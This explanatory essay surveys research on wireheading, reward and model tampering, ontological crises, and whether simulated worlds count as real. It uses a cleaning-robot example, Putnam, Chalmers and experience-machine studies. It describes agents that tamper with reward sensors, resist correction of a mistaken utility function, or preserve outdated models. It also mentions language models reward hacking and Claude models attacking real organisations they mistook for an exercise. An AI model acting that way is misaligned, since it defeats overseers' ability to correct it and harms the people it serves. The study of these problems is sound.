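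Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed giving agents goals about the inferred world to prevent self-delusion. He also wanted an approach that would work for many kinds of agent, unlike the specialised goal of the knowledge-seeking agent. In his approach, the agent first infers a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model.

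He explains the idea with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this mental picture that they are reasonably happy. Since he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the picture inaccurate.

In Hibbard's formula, h is the agent's history of actions and observations, q is the model that best explains it, and z is one possible history of the model's hidden states:

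u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

The agent calculates the utility of every hidden history that could explain what it has observed, then averages those utilities, weighted by the probability of each history.

Hibbard tested the idea on a small environment with three true-or-false variables. The agent can observe two of them and earns a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite value. The agent can overwrite both of its observations, but this would not help it guess and would keep it from noticing breaks in the pattern. Over 69 steps, there is about a 50% chance of at least one break. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model won't overwrite its observations.

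The proof covers only this example, and Hibbard acknowledges that he has not shown the same for a broad class of agents. The designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. They might specify "1 when John Smith is healthy" and rely on the agent to find something in its model that matches John Smith and his health. If the agent finds no match, it can't pursue the goal and has to fail or keep searching.

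Another limit is that, as Hibbard notes, an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs observations to predict what will happen. If the 1% chance in his example were zero, the agent could learn the pattern, stop looking and still guess correctly every time. It would be acting on the model alone, even though its goal was still about the hidden variable.

### Which version of the model scores the plan?

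A goal about clean rooms can still lead the robot to edit its model if its planning program is badly designed. To score a plan, the program has to estimate how many rooms will be clean at the end. It could make that estimate with the model the robot has now, M₀, or with the model the robot will have after carrying out plan a, M_a:

present score = E[clean rooms after a, according to M₀]

later score = E[clean rooms after a, according to M_a]

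| Plan | Score from the present model | Score from the later model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 5 |
| Use the delusion box | 0 | 0 |
| Edit the model | 0 | 10 |

The robot's present model predicts that the rooms will stay dirty after the edit, so the plan scores 0 under that model. The edited model would show all ten rooms as clean, so the plan scores 10 under that one. A robot whose goal is clean rooms therefore edits its model only if its program scores plans by the model it will have afterwards. A robot whose goal is marks on the map would make the edit in either case, because even its present model correctly predicts that there will be ten marks.

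The robot can still learn if it scores plans with its current model, because that model can predict that checking a room would be useful.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved related results about agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. They compared three ways of planning:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives every situation the maximum utility of 1, for a total of 1/(1 − γ).
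- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but doesn't take into account that a modification would change its later actions. It is therefore indifferent to modifications and may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how it would act after a modification. If its first policy is optimal, it makes only modifications that keep its behaviour optimal by its original standard.

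In one example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. The hedonistic version uses the bug. The realistic version predicts that using the bug would remove its reason to win at chess, so it leaves its utility function alone.

The theorems assume that modifications don't affect the agent's beliefs, so they don't directly cover a robot that edits its world model, although the reasoning is similar. They also don't cover the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues point out that the realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins. Scoring plans by the present utility function helps only if that function measures the right thing.

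If its designers wrote the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will also resist their attempts to correct it. It may modify itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects.

A later paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), shows one way to avoid this resistance. It distinguishes between tampering with the reward function, the program that calculates the reward, and tampering with its inputs, as the delusion box does.

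The example of reward-function tampering is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change the reward for each object by stepping on certain squares.

A standard agent makes both objects valuable and collects both. An agent that uses its present reward function and plans for possible changes to it avoids the user and collects rocks. A third agent also uses its present reward function, but plans as if that function will never change. It has no reason to avoid the user or to tamper, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. However, its behaviour can be inconsistent. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area before the correction and then have to remove them.

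### What does the reward stand for?

Engineers often use rewards because they can't write down exactly what they want. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) suggest that an agent could treat reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. They compare an ordinary reward-seeking agent to someone who would enter Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that offers pleasant illusions.

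Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, an agent that treats reward as evidence values each action exactly as an ordinary reward-seeking agent would. It could therefore still tamper with its reward sensor to produce evidence that it had already achieved something valuable.

Their solution has the agent make two predictions about the reward r in a state s. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will actually receive that reward, including through a faulty or altered sensor. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function would give that reward. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action could lead to.

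Suppose the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that its owners would give full marks to a flat with ten dirty rooms. If it altered its reward sensor, it would be certain to receive full marks. The two predictions differ, so the rule forbids the alteration. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Seeing milk is evidence that it is there, but deciding to look should not make milk more likely. Holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes breaks this rule.

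They prove that an agent with this restriction optimises the state of the world according to its current beliefs about the true utility function. The designers don't have to list every form of tampering. The analysis covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and assumes at least one permitted action exists. It also leaves open how to give the agent initial beliefs that make the two predictions agree whenever the sensor works properly.

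An agent with an extremely detailed world model may still not know what its reward stands for. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes two hypotheses that an agent might form. Both contain a very accurate copy of the real world, in which the agent's actions take place. They differ in whether the reward is the satisfaction of the human operators in that copy or the number someone enters on a certain keyboard.

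As long as the operators enter numbers that match their satisfaction, the agent can't tell from its rewards whether they depend on the state of the world or on a record that people make of it.

An example with invented numbers shows why an agent might test which hypothesis is true. Suppose it considers the hypotheses equally likely, and honest work earns 0.7 points per step under both. Taking over the keyboard earns 1 point per step if the keyboard determines the reward and 0 if satisfaction does. Over 100 steps, honest work earns 70 points. If the agent instead tries the keyboard for one step and then continues with whichever option earns more, it gets 100 points under the first hypothesis and 69.3 under the second, averaging about 85. An ordinary Bayesian agent would therefore tamper to learn which hypothesis is true.

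Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that selects its most probable hypotheses and judges each policy by its worst result under any of them. In this example, the worst result is 69.3 points for the test and 70 for honest work, so the agent keeps working. This protection works only if the satisfaction hypothesis is among those the agent selects. Cohen and Hutter present the argument about the keyboard as informal, and the ideal agent's beliefs are generally impractical to calculate.

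### When the model's terms change

An agent has to define a goal about the world in terms of its model's ontology, which is the set of states and objects the model uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens when the agent adopts a better model that no longer uses those terms. The agent faces an ontological crisis if the new ontology leaves its original goal undefined.

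One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal now means before it can plan.

He tested a translation method on a simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five positions.

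The method searches for translations between the models that let each one imitate the other as closely as possible. For example, it translates a position in the new model into the old one, predicts the result of a move there, and translates the result back. The best translation from ten runs matched the two ends of the corridor correctly and split the new model's middle position almost evenly between the old model's two interior positions. The agent's goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end.

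de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. The corridor also has an obvious right answer, which many real changes would not. The cleaning robot's first model might describe each room as either clean or dirty. A better model might record the amount and type of dust on every square centimetre, with no state called "clean". The robot could then define a clean room by the weight of the dust or by whether a person can see it. The two definitions might agree about every room it has cleaned so far but disagree about a thin layer of dust that is invisible and causes allergies.

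A goal about observations would avoid this crisis, because the sensor can produce the same readings whatever model the robot uses. But it would also give the robot a reason to use the delusion box.

The problem can occur even when the two models agree about the world. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider a reward function whose input is the agent's belief state, an idea they credit to Hibbard. A model might represent a 90% probability that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then treat the room as probably dirty and could encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the flat had changed.

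Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that plans for such changes may have a reason to preserve its present model. A robot that wants clean rooms might resist an improvement to its model, in case the improvement changes what its goal refers to. It would keep the outdated model because it wants the real rooms to be clean, without valuing the model itself.

The remedy is similar to the one for the reward function. The agent plans as if it will always use its current model, so it has no reason to influence later versions. The result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function also has to evaluate belief states correctly. Otherwise, the agent might earn reward by entering a belief state that the function evaluates incorrectly.

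Giving an AI system a goal raises a related difficulty. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values concern latent variables, which are things people include in their models of the world but don't observe directly. He imagines an AI system that learns a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, the person may rank that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide, even though they would strongly prefer the world without it.

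*The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a summary of Wentworth's argument, concludes that a system trained only on such rankings would optimise people's estimates of what they value. Similarly, a robot that learns from its owners' reactions to photographs could learn to push dirt under the rug.

The owners care about the actual floor, but they can describe it only in terms of their own model, and the robot's model may have nothing that corresponds to what they mean. With a more accurate world model, the robot could better predict both the dirt under the rug and the owners' approval, but it would still need to know which of the two to care about.

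### Do trained agents seek reward at all?

Most of these arguments assume an agent that deliberately maximises some quantity. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner objects that training an agent with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, for example, a reward optimiser would choose the reward over the pizza.

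In Turner's view, reward changes an agent during training by strengthening the computations that led to it. If the robot receives reward after cleaning, training may strengthen its tendency to clean without making it desire the reward. If it never uses a delusion box during training, reward never strengthens a tendency to use one. The trained robot might then ignore the box, even if it knew the box would produce more reward.

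In a note added in 2023, Turner says the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy according to the rewards it receives. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a later forum post, reports that the writer Gwern disputes Turner's conclusion for a broad range of other algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that could settle how many algorithms the conclusion covers. Some planning programs do aim at reward in a straightforward sense, because they compare possible actions by predicted reward.

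This weakens Turner's objection for agents with world models. A model-free robot has to use the box at least once before the resulting reward can strengthen that behaviour. A model-based robot could discover the box in a rollout if its model predicts what the box would do. If the robot plans by predicted reward, it might choose the box at the first opportunity. If it trains on predicted rewards, the rollouts could strengthen the behaviour before the robot ever uses the box.

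Whether an agent keeps learning also matters. *Two Notions of a Goal*, an essay that discusses Turner's claim, separates the states an agent aims for from the measure of success that shapes those aims. Once training has ended, reward can no longer change what the robot aims for. But if the robot keeps learning while it works, a single accidental use of the box could make the robot more likely to use it again.

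Evidence from recent systems is harder to interpret than either side's argument suggests. Some of Turner's critics point to reward hacking, in which language models such as Claude get a high score without doing the intended task. Reward hacking shows that training can reinforce a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the model values the score itself. The shortcut may be a learned habit, as cleaning might be for the robot. The Anthropic incidents don't settle the question either, because the models did not set out to obtain false observations.

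A more direct test would be to offer a trained robot a choice between cleaning the flat for no reward and receiving full reward in a dirty flat. The researchers would first have to establish that the robot understood both outcomes. A robot that ignores a delusion box because it can't predict what the box does may choose it once its model improves.

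## Would a perfect simulation count as reality for the agent?

Suppose the cleaning robot's model of the flat became so good that the robot could not distinguish it from the real flat by any observation. Chaos, limited memory and a changing world rule out such a model in practice. Even if it were possible, it is unclear whether the robot's beliefs inside the simulation would be false, and whether the robot would lose anything by staying there.

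### When an agent cannot detect the difference

Medici, LaValle and Sakçak (2025), in *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents*, worked out how to keep a robot fooled. Their robot crosses a plane towards a goal and finds its position from the signals of three towers. If a tower transmits with strength s, a robot at distance D measures

r = s / (1 + D²)

The robot's model assumes that every tower always transmits with a fixed strength c. It can therefore turn each measurement into a distance,

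d = √(c/r − 1)

and draw a circle of that radius around the tower. It takes its position to be the point where the three circles meet.

A second agent, called the producer, controls the real strength of the towers. Suppose c is 100 and the robot is 3 metres from a tower, so it should measure 10. If the producer lowers the tower's strength to 20, the robot measures 2 and calculates that it is 7 metres away. The producer has to adjust all three towers together, because the robot will find no possible position if the circles don't meet.

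Medici and colleagues distinguish a robot's intrinsic model, which contains the states it considers possible and what it would observe in each, from an extrinsic model, which describes how things really are. The robot's internal state is plausible if it fits at least one state in the intrinsic model. An illusion is a plausible internal state that doesn't correspond to the real state of the world. An agent therefore cannot detect an illusion as long as every observation fits its intrinsic model.

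In their simulated test, the robot started at (20, 30) and headed for (40, 40), while the producer wanted it at (0, 0). At each step, the robot moved 30% of the distance it believed was left. To drive it away from its goal, the producer had to make it believe it had overshot and needed to turn back. After 31 steps, the robot believed it had reached its goal, but it was actually at the producer's destination, about 57 units from that goal.

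A more advanced robot also checked its movement and accepted a new position only if it was close enough to the last one. The producer could still mislead it by shifting the robot's position estimate in small steps, but this took 64 steps. The more detailed intrinsic model made the illusion slower to create but did not prevent it. These results assume that the producer knows the robot's exact position and program, and that the robot has no defences against false signals.

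A perfect simulation would give the producer control of every observation and would match even the best intrinsic model. No observation could then change the robot's beliefs about whether it was in the simulation or the real world, as with the sensor fault that looked exactly like dirt. If the robot starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that it is in a simulation, it will still think so after a lifetime of experiments.

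That makes the simulation undetectable, but the robot's beliefs may still be true. To call something an illusion, Medici and colleagues have to specify which state of the world each state in the robot's model stands for. This is obvious for a robot misled by towers, because its estimate stands for its real position, but much less obvious for a robot that has spent its whole life in a simulated kitchen.

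### What a brain in a vat can refer to

Philosophers usually discuss this problem by imagining a brain in a vat whose sensory signals all come from a computer. The sceptic argues that nobody can know they are not such a brain, so nobody knows anything about the outside world. Hilary Putnam replied in 1981 with an argument that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat*, is based on semantic externalism, the view that what a person's words mean depends partly on their surroundings.

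Putnam's best-known illustration is Twin Earth, a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. When people there say "water", they refer to that liquid, even if everything in their heads is the same as in the heads of people on Earth.

By the same reasoning, a lifelong brain in a vat uses "brain" and "vat" to refer to things in its simulated world. It isn't a simulated brain in a simulated vat, so its thought "I am a brain in a vat" would be false. The thought would also be false for anyone outside a vat, so Putnam concluded that it is false whoever has it.

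*The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) replies that the sceptic only needs to reword the hypothesis. It calls a being "envatted" if its cognitive system exchanges inputs and outputs with a computer simulation of a world. This definition doesn't depend on any particular substance or object in the speaker's surroundings, so a lifelong brain in a vat could think "I am envatted" and be right. The reply seems correct, but it doesn't refute Putnam's point about reference. When the brain thinks about a kitchen, it may well be thinking about a simulated one.

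The result changes if the agent knew the outside world first. Chalmers imagines being put into a simulation in which he flies to Las Vegas. His idea of Las Vegas comes from the world where he has spent most of his life, so his belief that he is in Las Vegas is false. His older beliefs, such as that he was born in Sydney, remain true.

A cleaning robot that learned about the real kitchen and then withdrew into a simulation would be in the same position. Its belief that the kitchen is clean would be false if the real floor were dirty, even if the simulated floor were clean. This case is closer to current systems than the lifelong vat is, because engineers fit most world models to records of the real world. But the robot might spend many more years in the simulated kitchen than it spent in the real one. Chalmers's explanation suggests that its words could eventually come to refer to the simulated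 kitchen, but does not specify when.

A robot that has trained only on a model's rollouts is harder to classify. It has never been in the real kitchen, but its model was built from another robot's recordings of that kitchen. Under a causal theory of reference, either the recordings or the computer could be the relevant cause. Chalmers similarly complains that such theories don't specify what sort of causal connection is enough.

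### A kitchen made of bits

Chalmers argues that a person who has always lived in a simulation is not deceived about most things. On his analysis, living in such a simulation means that computation underlies physics, that beings outside our space and time created our world, and that our minds lie outside that world but exchange signals with it. He thinks people could still have hands and tables could still exist if any of these claims were true. If physicists discovered a layer of computation beneath electrons, they would still believe in electrons but conclude that they are made of something unexpected.

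He then argues that the three claims, together with the claim that the creators designed the computation as a simulation, describe the same situation as life in a simulation. Anyone who accepts that tables would exist if these claims were true should therefore accept that they would exist in a simulation, though they would consist of bits.

Chalmers's *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his later book on virtual worlds, gives a shorter version of the argument. Chalmers argues that photons are whatever plays the role of photons in physics. In a simulation, digital entities play that role, so photons there are digital entities. The argument depends on a form of structuralism, the view that the truth of everyday claims about the world depends mainly on the world's causal structure. A simulation of a whole world would have roughly the same structure as the world it simulates.

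Whether a simulated kitchen counts as a kitchen depends on who is using the word. Chalmers says that people outside the simulation should call it a virtual kitchen, because they use "kitchen" to refer to physical kitchens. For a robot that has always been inside the simulation, the word refers to digital kitchens, so its belief that it is in a kitchen is true.

One objection is that a simulated kitchen has no spatial arrangement, because the bits that represent the stove need not be anywhere near those that represent the sink. Chalmers replies that some physicists take seriously the idea that space itself emerges from something non-spatial, yet nobody would conclude from this that kitchens have no layout. Someone who thinks that "next to" means more than a pattern of causes and experiences will probably not accept that reply.

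A simulation could also produce perfect observations without having the causal structure Chalmers's argument needs. An enormous lookup table could list the correct camera image for every possible sequence of the robot's actions. The robot could never tell the table from the flat, but the table would contain only images of a stove and a pan, not a stove that heats a pan. An argument from shared causal structure would therefore not show that this kitchen is real. Chalmers's requirement is much stricter than matching observations, since he asks for computational elements that correspond to every particle.

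Learned world models usually fall far short of a perfect simulation. They tend to leave out microscopic detail and generate a place only when the agent goes there. Chalmers considers simulations with each of these gaps and concludes that objects near the inhabitant would still exist, but many of the inhabitant's beliefs about distant places or physics would be false. If the robot's model generates the study only when the robot opens the door, the robot's belief that there is a dirty floor behind the closed door is false.

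The robot's beliefs about other minds could still be false in a perfect simulation. Chalmers thinks the meaning of "water" depends on the speaker's surroundings, but the meanings of words such as "friend" and "experience" don't. Suppose the robot's goal is for the children in the flat to be comfortable. A digital floor may count as clean in the robot's sense of the word, but a digital child is comfortable only if it has experiences. Chalmers leaves open in this essay whether computation is enough to produce them.

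In *Chalmers on virtual reality*, Koch accepts Chalmers's conclusion about permanent simulations for the sake of argument, but rejects it for temporary ones, such as those entered with a headset. Koch lists five signs of reality from Chalmers's book: a thing exists, has causal powers, doesn't depend on anyone's mind, is roughly as people believe it to be, and is a genuine example of its kind. Chalmers admits that a Coke in virtual reality is not a genuine Coke, but thinks the first four signs are enough to call it real.

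Koch replies that ordinary role-play also has those four features. If two people dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out a rescue, the people exist and affect each other, they don't depend on an onlooker's mind, and nobody has to be fooled, but Gandalf is still fictional. Koch concludes that the digital object behind the virtual Coke is real but the Coke is a fiction. On his view, a robot that visits a simulated kitchen and remembers the real one has entered a fiction, even if a lifelong inhabitant of the same simulation has not.

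*Virtual Realism* (2019), a comment on lectures by Chalmers, argues that if his view is sound, it should also cover objects in scientific simulations, so a storm inside a weather model would be a real digital object. In his 2003 essay, Chalmers had said that a simulation with no connection to anyone's experience is simply a simulation. By that standard, a rollout used by a planner to compare two routes is only a calculation about the flat.

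### When the agent generates the simulation itself

In most of these thought experiments, someone else runs the computer. An agent runs its own world model, so its situation is more like a dream, which Chalmers also discusses. He says that if he is dreaming now after years of waking life, many of his beliefs about his present surroundings are false. If he has always been dreaming, his view is that the objects around him do exist but consist partly of his own mental processes.

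This conclusion fits less well with the signs of reality that Koch lists. Objects in a shared virtual world continue to exist when one user takes off the headset. But a kitchen that exists only in the robot's model disappears when the robot stops running the model, so it depends on the robot's mind in a way that the real kitchen doesn't. This dependence gives the agent's own simulation a weaker claim to be a separate world than a simulation that somebody else maintains. It doesn't refute Chalmers, because he treats independence from minds as a useful sign of reality and allows exceptions.

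The difference could also affect how the robot learns. In a simulation that someone else runs, the robot's predictions about the simulated kitchen can be wrong. In its own model, the same program may supply both the prediction and the result. The robot could still be surprised, because the model may draw outcomes at random or have consequences the robot hasn't worked out. But the model itself couldn't be wrong, since there would be no separate kitchen for it to match.

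### Experience as a model

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that people already live inside a model of the world, which the brain constructs and which they normally can't recognise as a model. He calls such a model transparent because people seem to look straight through it at the things it represents. Someone looking at a red cup is aware of the cup but not of the processing that produced the experience. In a lucid dream, by contrast, the dreamer knows that the scene comes from their own mind.

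Predictive processing is a family of theories about how the brain might build such a model. On these theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and uses any errors in its predictions to correct itself. The philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have both defended this view, and Seth describes perception as a "controlled hallucination".

Even if all experience is a model, the model has not replaced the world, because in Seth's account the senses control it. If somebody moves a cup while a person is reaching for it, the person sees that it has moved and adjusts their reach. The model therefore mediates between the person and the cup. In an ordinary dream, this correction largely stops, and the dreamer may accept almost anything until they wake up.

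Transparency shows that a feeling of direct contact is poor evidence of contact, since a dreamer can have the same feeling, but it doesn't show that contact is missing. The cart-and-pole agent that Freeman and colleagues trained is a simple parallel, although nothing suggests that it had experiences. It couldn't tell real frames from its model's output, but the real frames still corrected it.

### The experience machine

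A person might accept that a simulated world is real and undetectable and still not want to move there. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought that people have reasons to refuse the machine, so experience can't be all that matters. *Experience machine*, a set of online reading notes, lists three reasons from his book: people want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a deeper reality.

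Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the argument can't be a strict proof, because what most people value may differ from what is valuable. It works better as an inference to the best explanation. If most people still prefer reality when a machine offers more pleasure, the best explanation may be that reality has some value of its own.

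Felipe De Brigard proposed another explanation in 2010, that people prefer the life they already have. He told students that they had been living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Some heard nothing about their real lives, and others heard that they were really prisoners or rich artists in Monaco. Dan Weijers later asked about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither was more familiar to him. The table combines figures from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, The Chronicle of Higher Education and Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017).

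| Experiment | Choice | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original machine | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an unknown real life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for a maximum-security prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for life as a rich artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, with the machine much more enjoyable | 82 | about 45% |
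| Rowland | Boris, with both lives equally happy | 81 | 90% |

De Brigard's results suggest that attachment to the status quo explains part of the original reaction. If people simply wanted contact with reality, far more than half should have left the machine for Monaco. But each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student, and the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Rowland also repeats Weijers's objection that De Brigard reversed the bias rather than removing it, because the machine had become the familiar option.

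Weijers's version controls for familiarity but makes the machine much more pleasant, so someone who values reality could still choose the machine if they valued pleasure more. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine was safer or more pleasant.

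Some participants also did not accept the thought experiment's terms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the people who refused Nozick's original machine in Weijers's study did so for reasons such as fear that it would break down, although the story ruled this out. Rowland's participants read that the machine would not malfunction, so his result is harder to explain this way. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still argues that attachment to the status quo and aversion to risk may explain the reluctance to plug in, and cites users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning there.

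Together, the experiments suggest that many people place some value on reality but will give it up for enough pleasure or to avoid a drastic change. The experiments measure opinions about what is good for a person, so they can't show that reality has value for everyone.

In reply to Nozick, Chalmers argues that life in a sufficiently rich virtual world would be about as valuable as life on a terraformed planet (one that engineers have made habitable), which would be about as valuable as ordinary life. He also argues that people in a virtual world can make real decisions, while Nozick's experience machine plays experiences chosen in advance. His argument therefore defends some simulated lives, but not life in the machine.

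In Nozick's case, many people seem to care more about the world than about their own observations, so an artificial agent could coherently do the same. Whether a particular robot does depends on its utility function, as with the delusion box. The timing of the choice also matters, because a robot that couldn't tell the simulation from the flat once inside could still tell them apart before entering. If it wants the real rooms to be clean, it can predict that they will get dirty while it is away.

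### What follows from the hardware

The strongest argument that a simulation cannot fully replace the environment is that a physical machine has to run it. Chalmers accepts that the computation behind a simulated world runs on processes in its creators' world. The machine needs electricity and cooling, and anyone with access to it can turn it off. However real the simulated flat may be to its inhabitants, it continues only while the outside world keeps the machine running.

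Nozick could assume that his experience machine would never break down, but an engineer can't assume that about a simulation. An agent in a simulation therefore still depends on the outside environment, even if Putnam is right about the agent's words and Chalmers is right that its world is real.

An agent that depends on the outside environment doesn't necessarily have to pay attention to it. People depend on their livers and on nuclear reactions in the sun, but most rarely think about either. Whether the agent should monitor its hardware depends on the value of the information it would get.

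Suppose the robot knows it lives in a simulation on a server in the basement. The server's cooling fails on 0.1% of days, and an unrepaired failure would end the simulation and lose the robot 10,000 points of future reward. Checking the basement through a camera each day reduces the robot's reward by 2 points but would let it prevent half the failures. Each check saves an expected 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 5 points, so the robot should check. If a technician already catches 90% of the failures, each check saves only 0.5 points, and the robot should ignore the basement.

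A robot that didn't know about the server couldn't make this calculation. In a perfect simulation, no observation would reveal the hardware, and a power cut would end the robot's observations. The robot would therefore have no way to protect the hardware it depended on completely. Even if the simulated flat had a server in its basement, dusting that server's fans wouldn't clean the real ones.

What the agent does or fails to do also affects people outside the simulation. If a robot stands idle in the hallway while it cleans simulated rooms, the family still has crumbs on the floor. The consequences can be worse if the agent's actions still reach the outside world, as they did when Claude models attacked real organisations that they had mistaken for part of an exercise. Proving that a simulated kitchen is real would not help the family, because their own kitchen would still be dirty.

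The people affected therefore have a reason to keep the robot connected to the flat, regardless of what the robot believes is real. The robot shares that reason only if its goal concerns them or their rooms. If its goal were a clean simulated flat, it might have a reason to protect the server and its power supply, but it would have no reason to sweep the family's floor.
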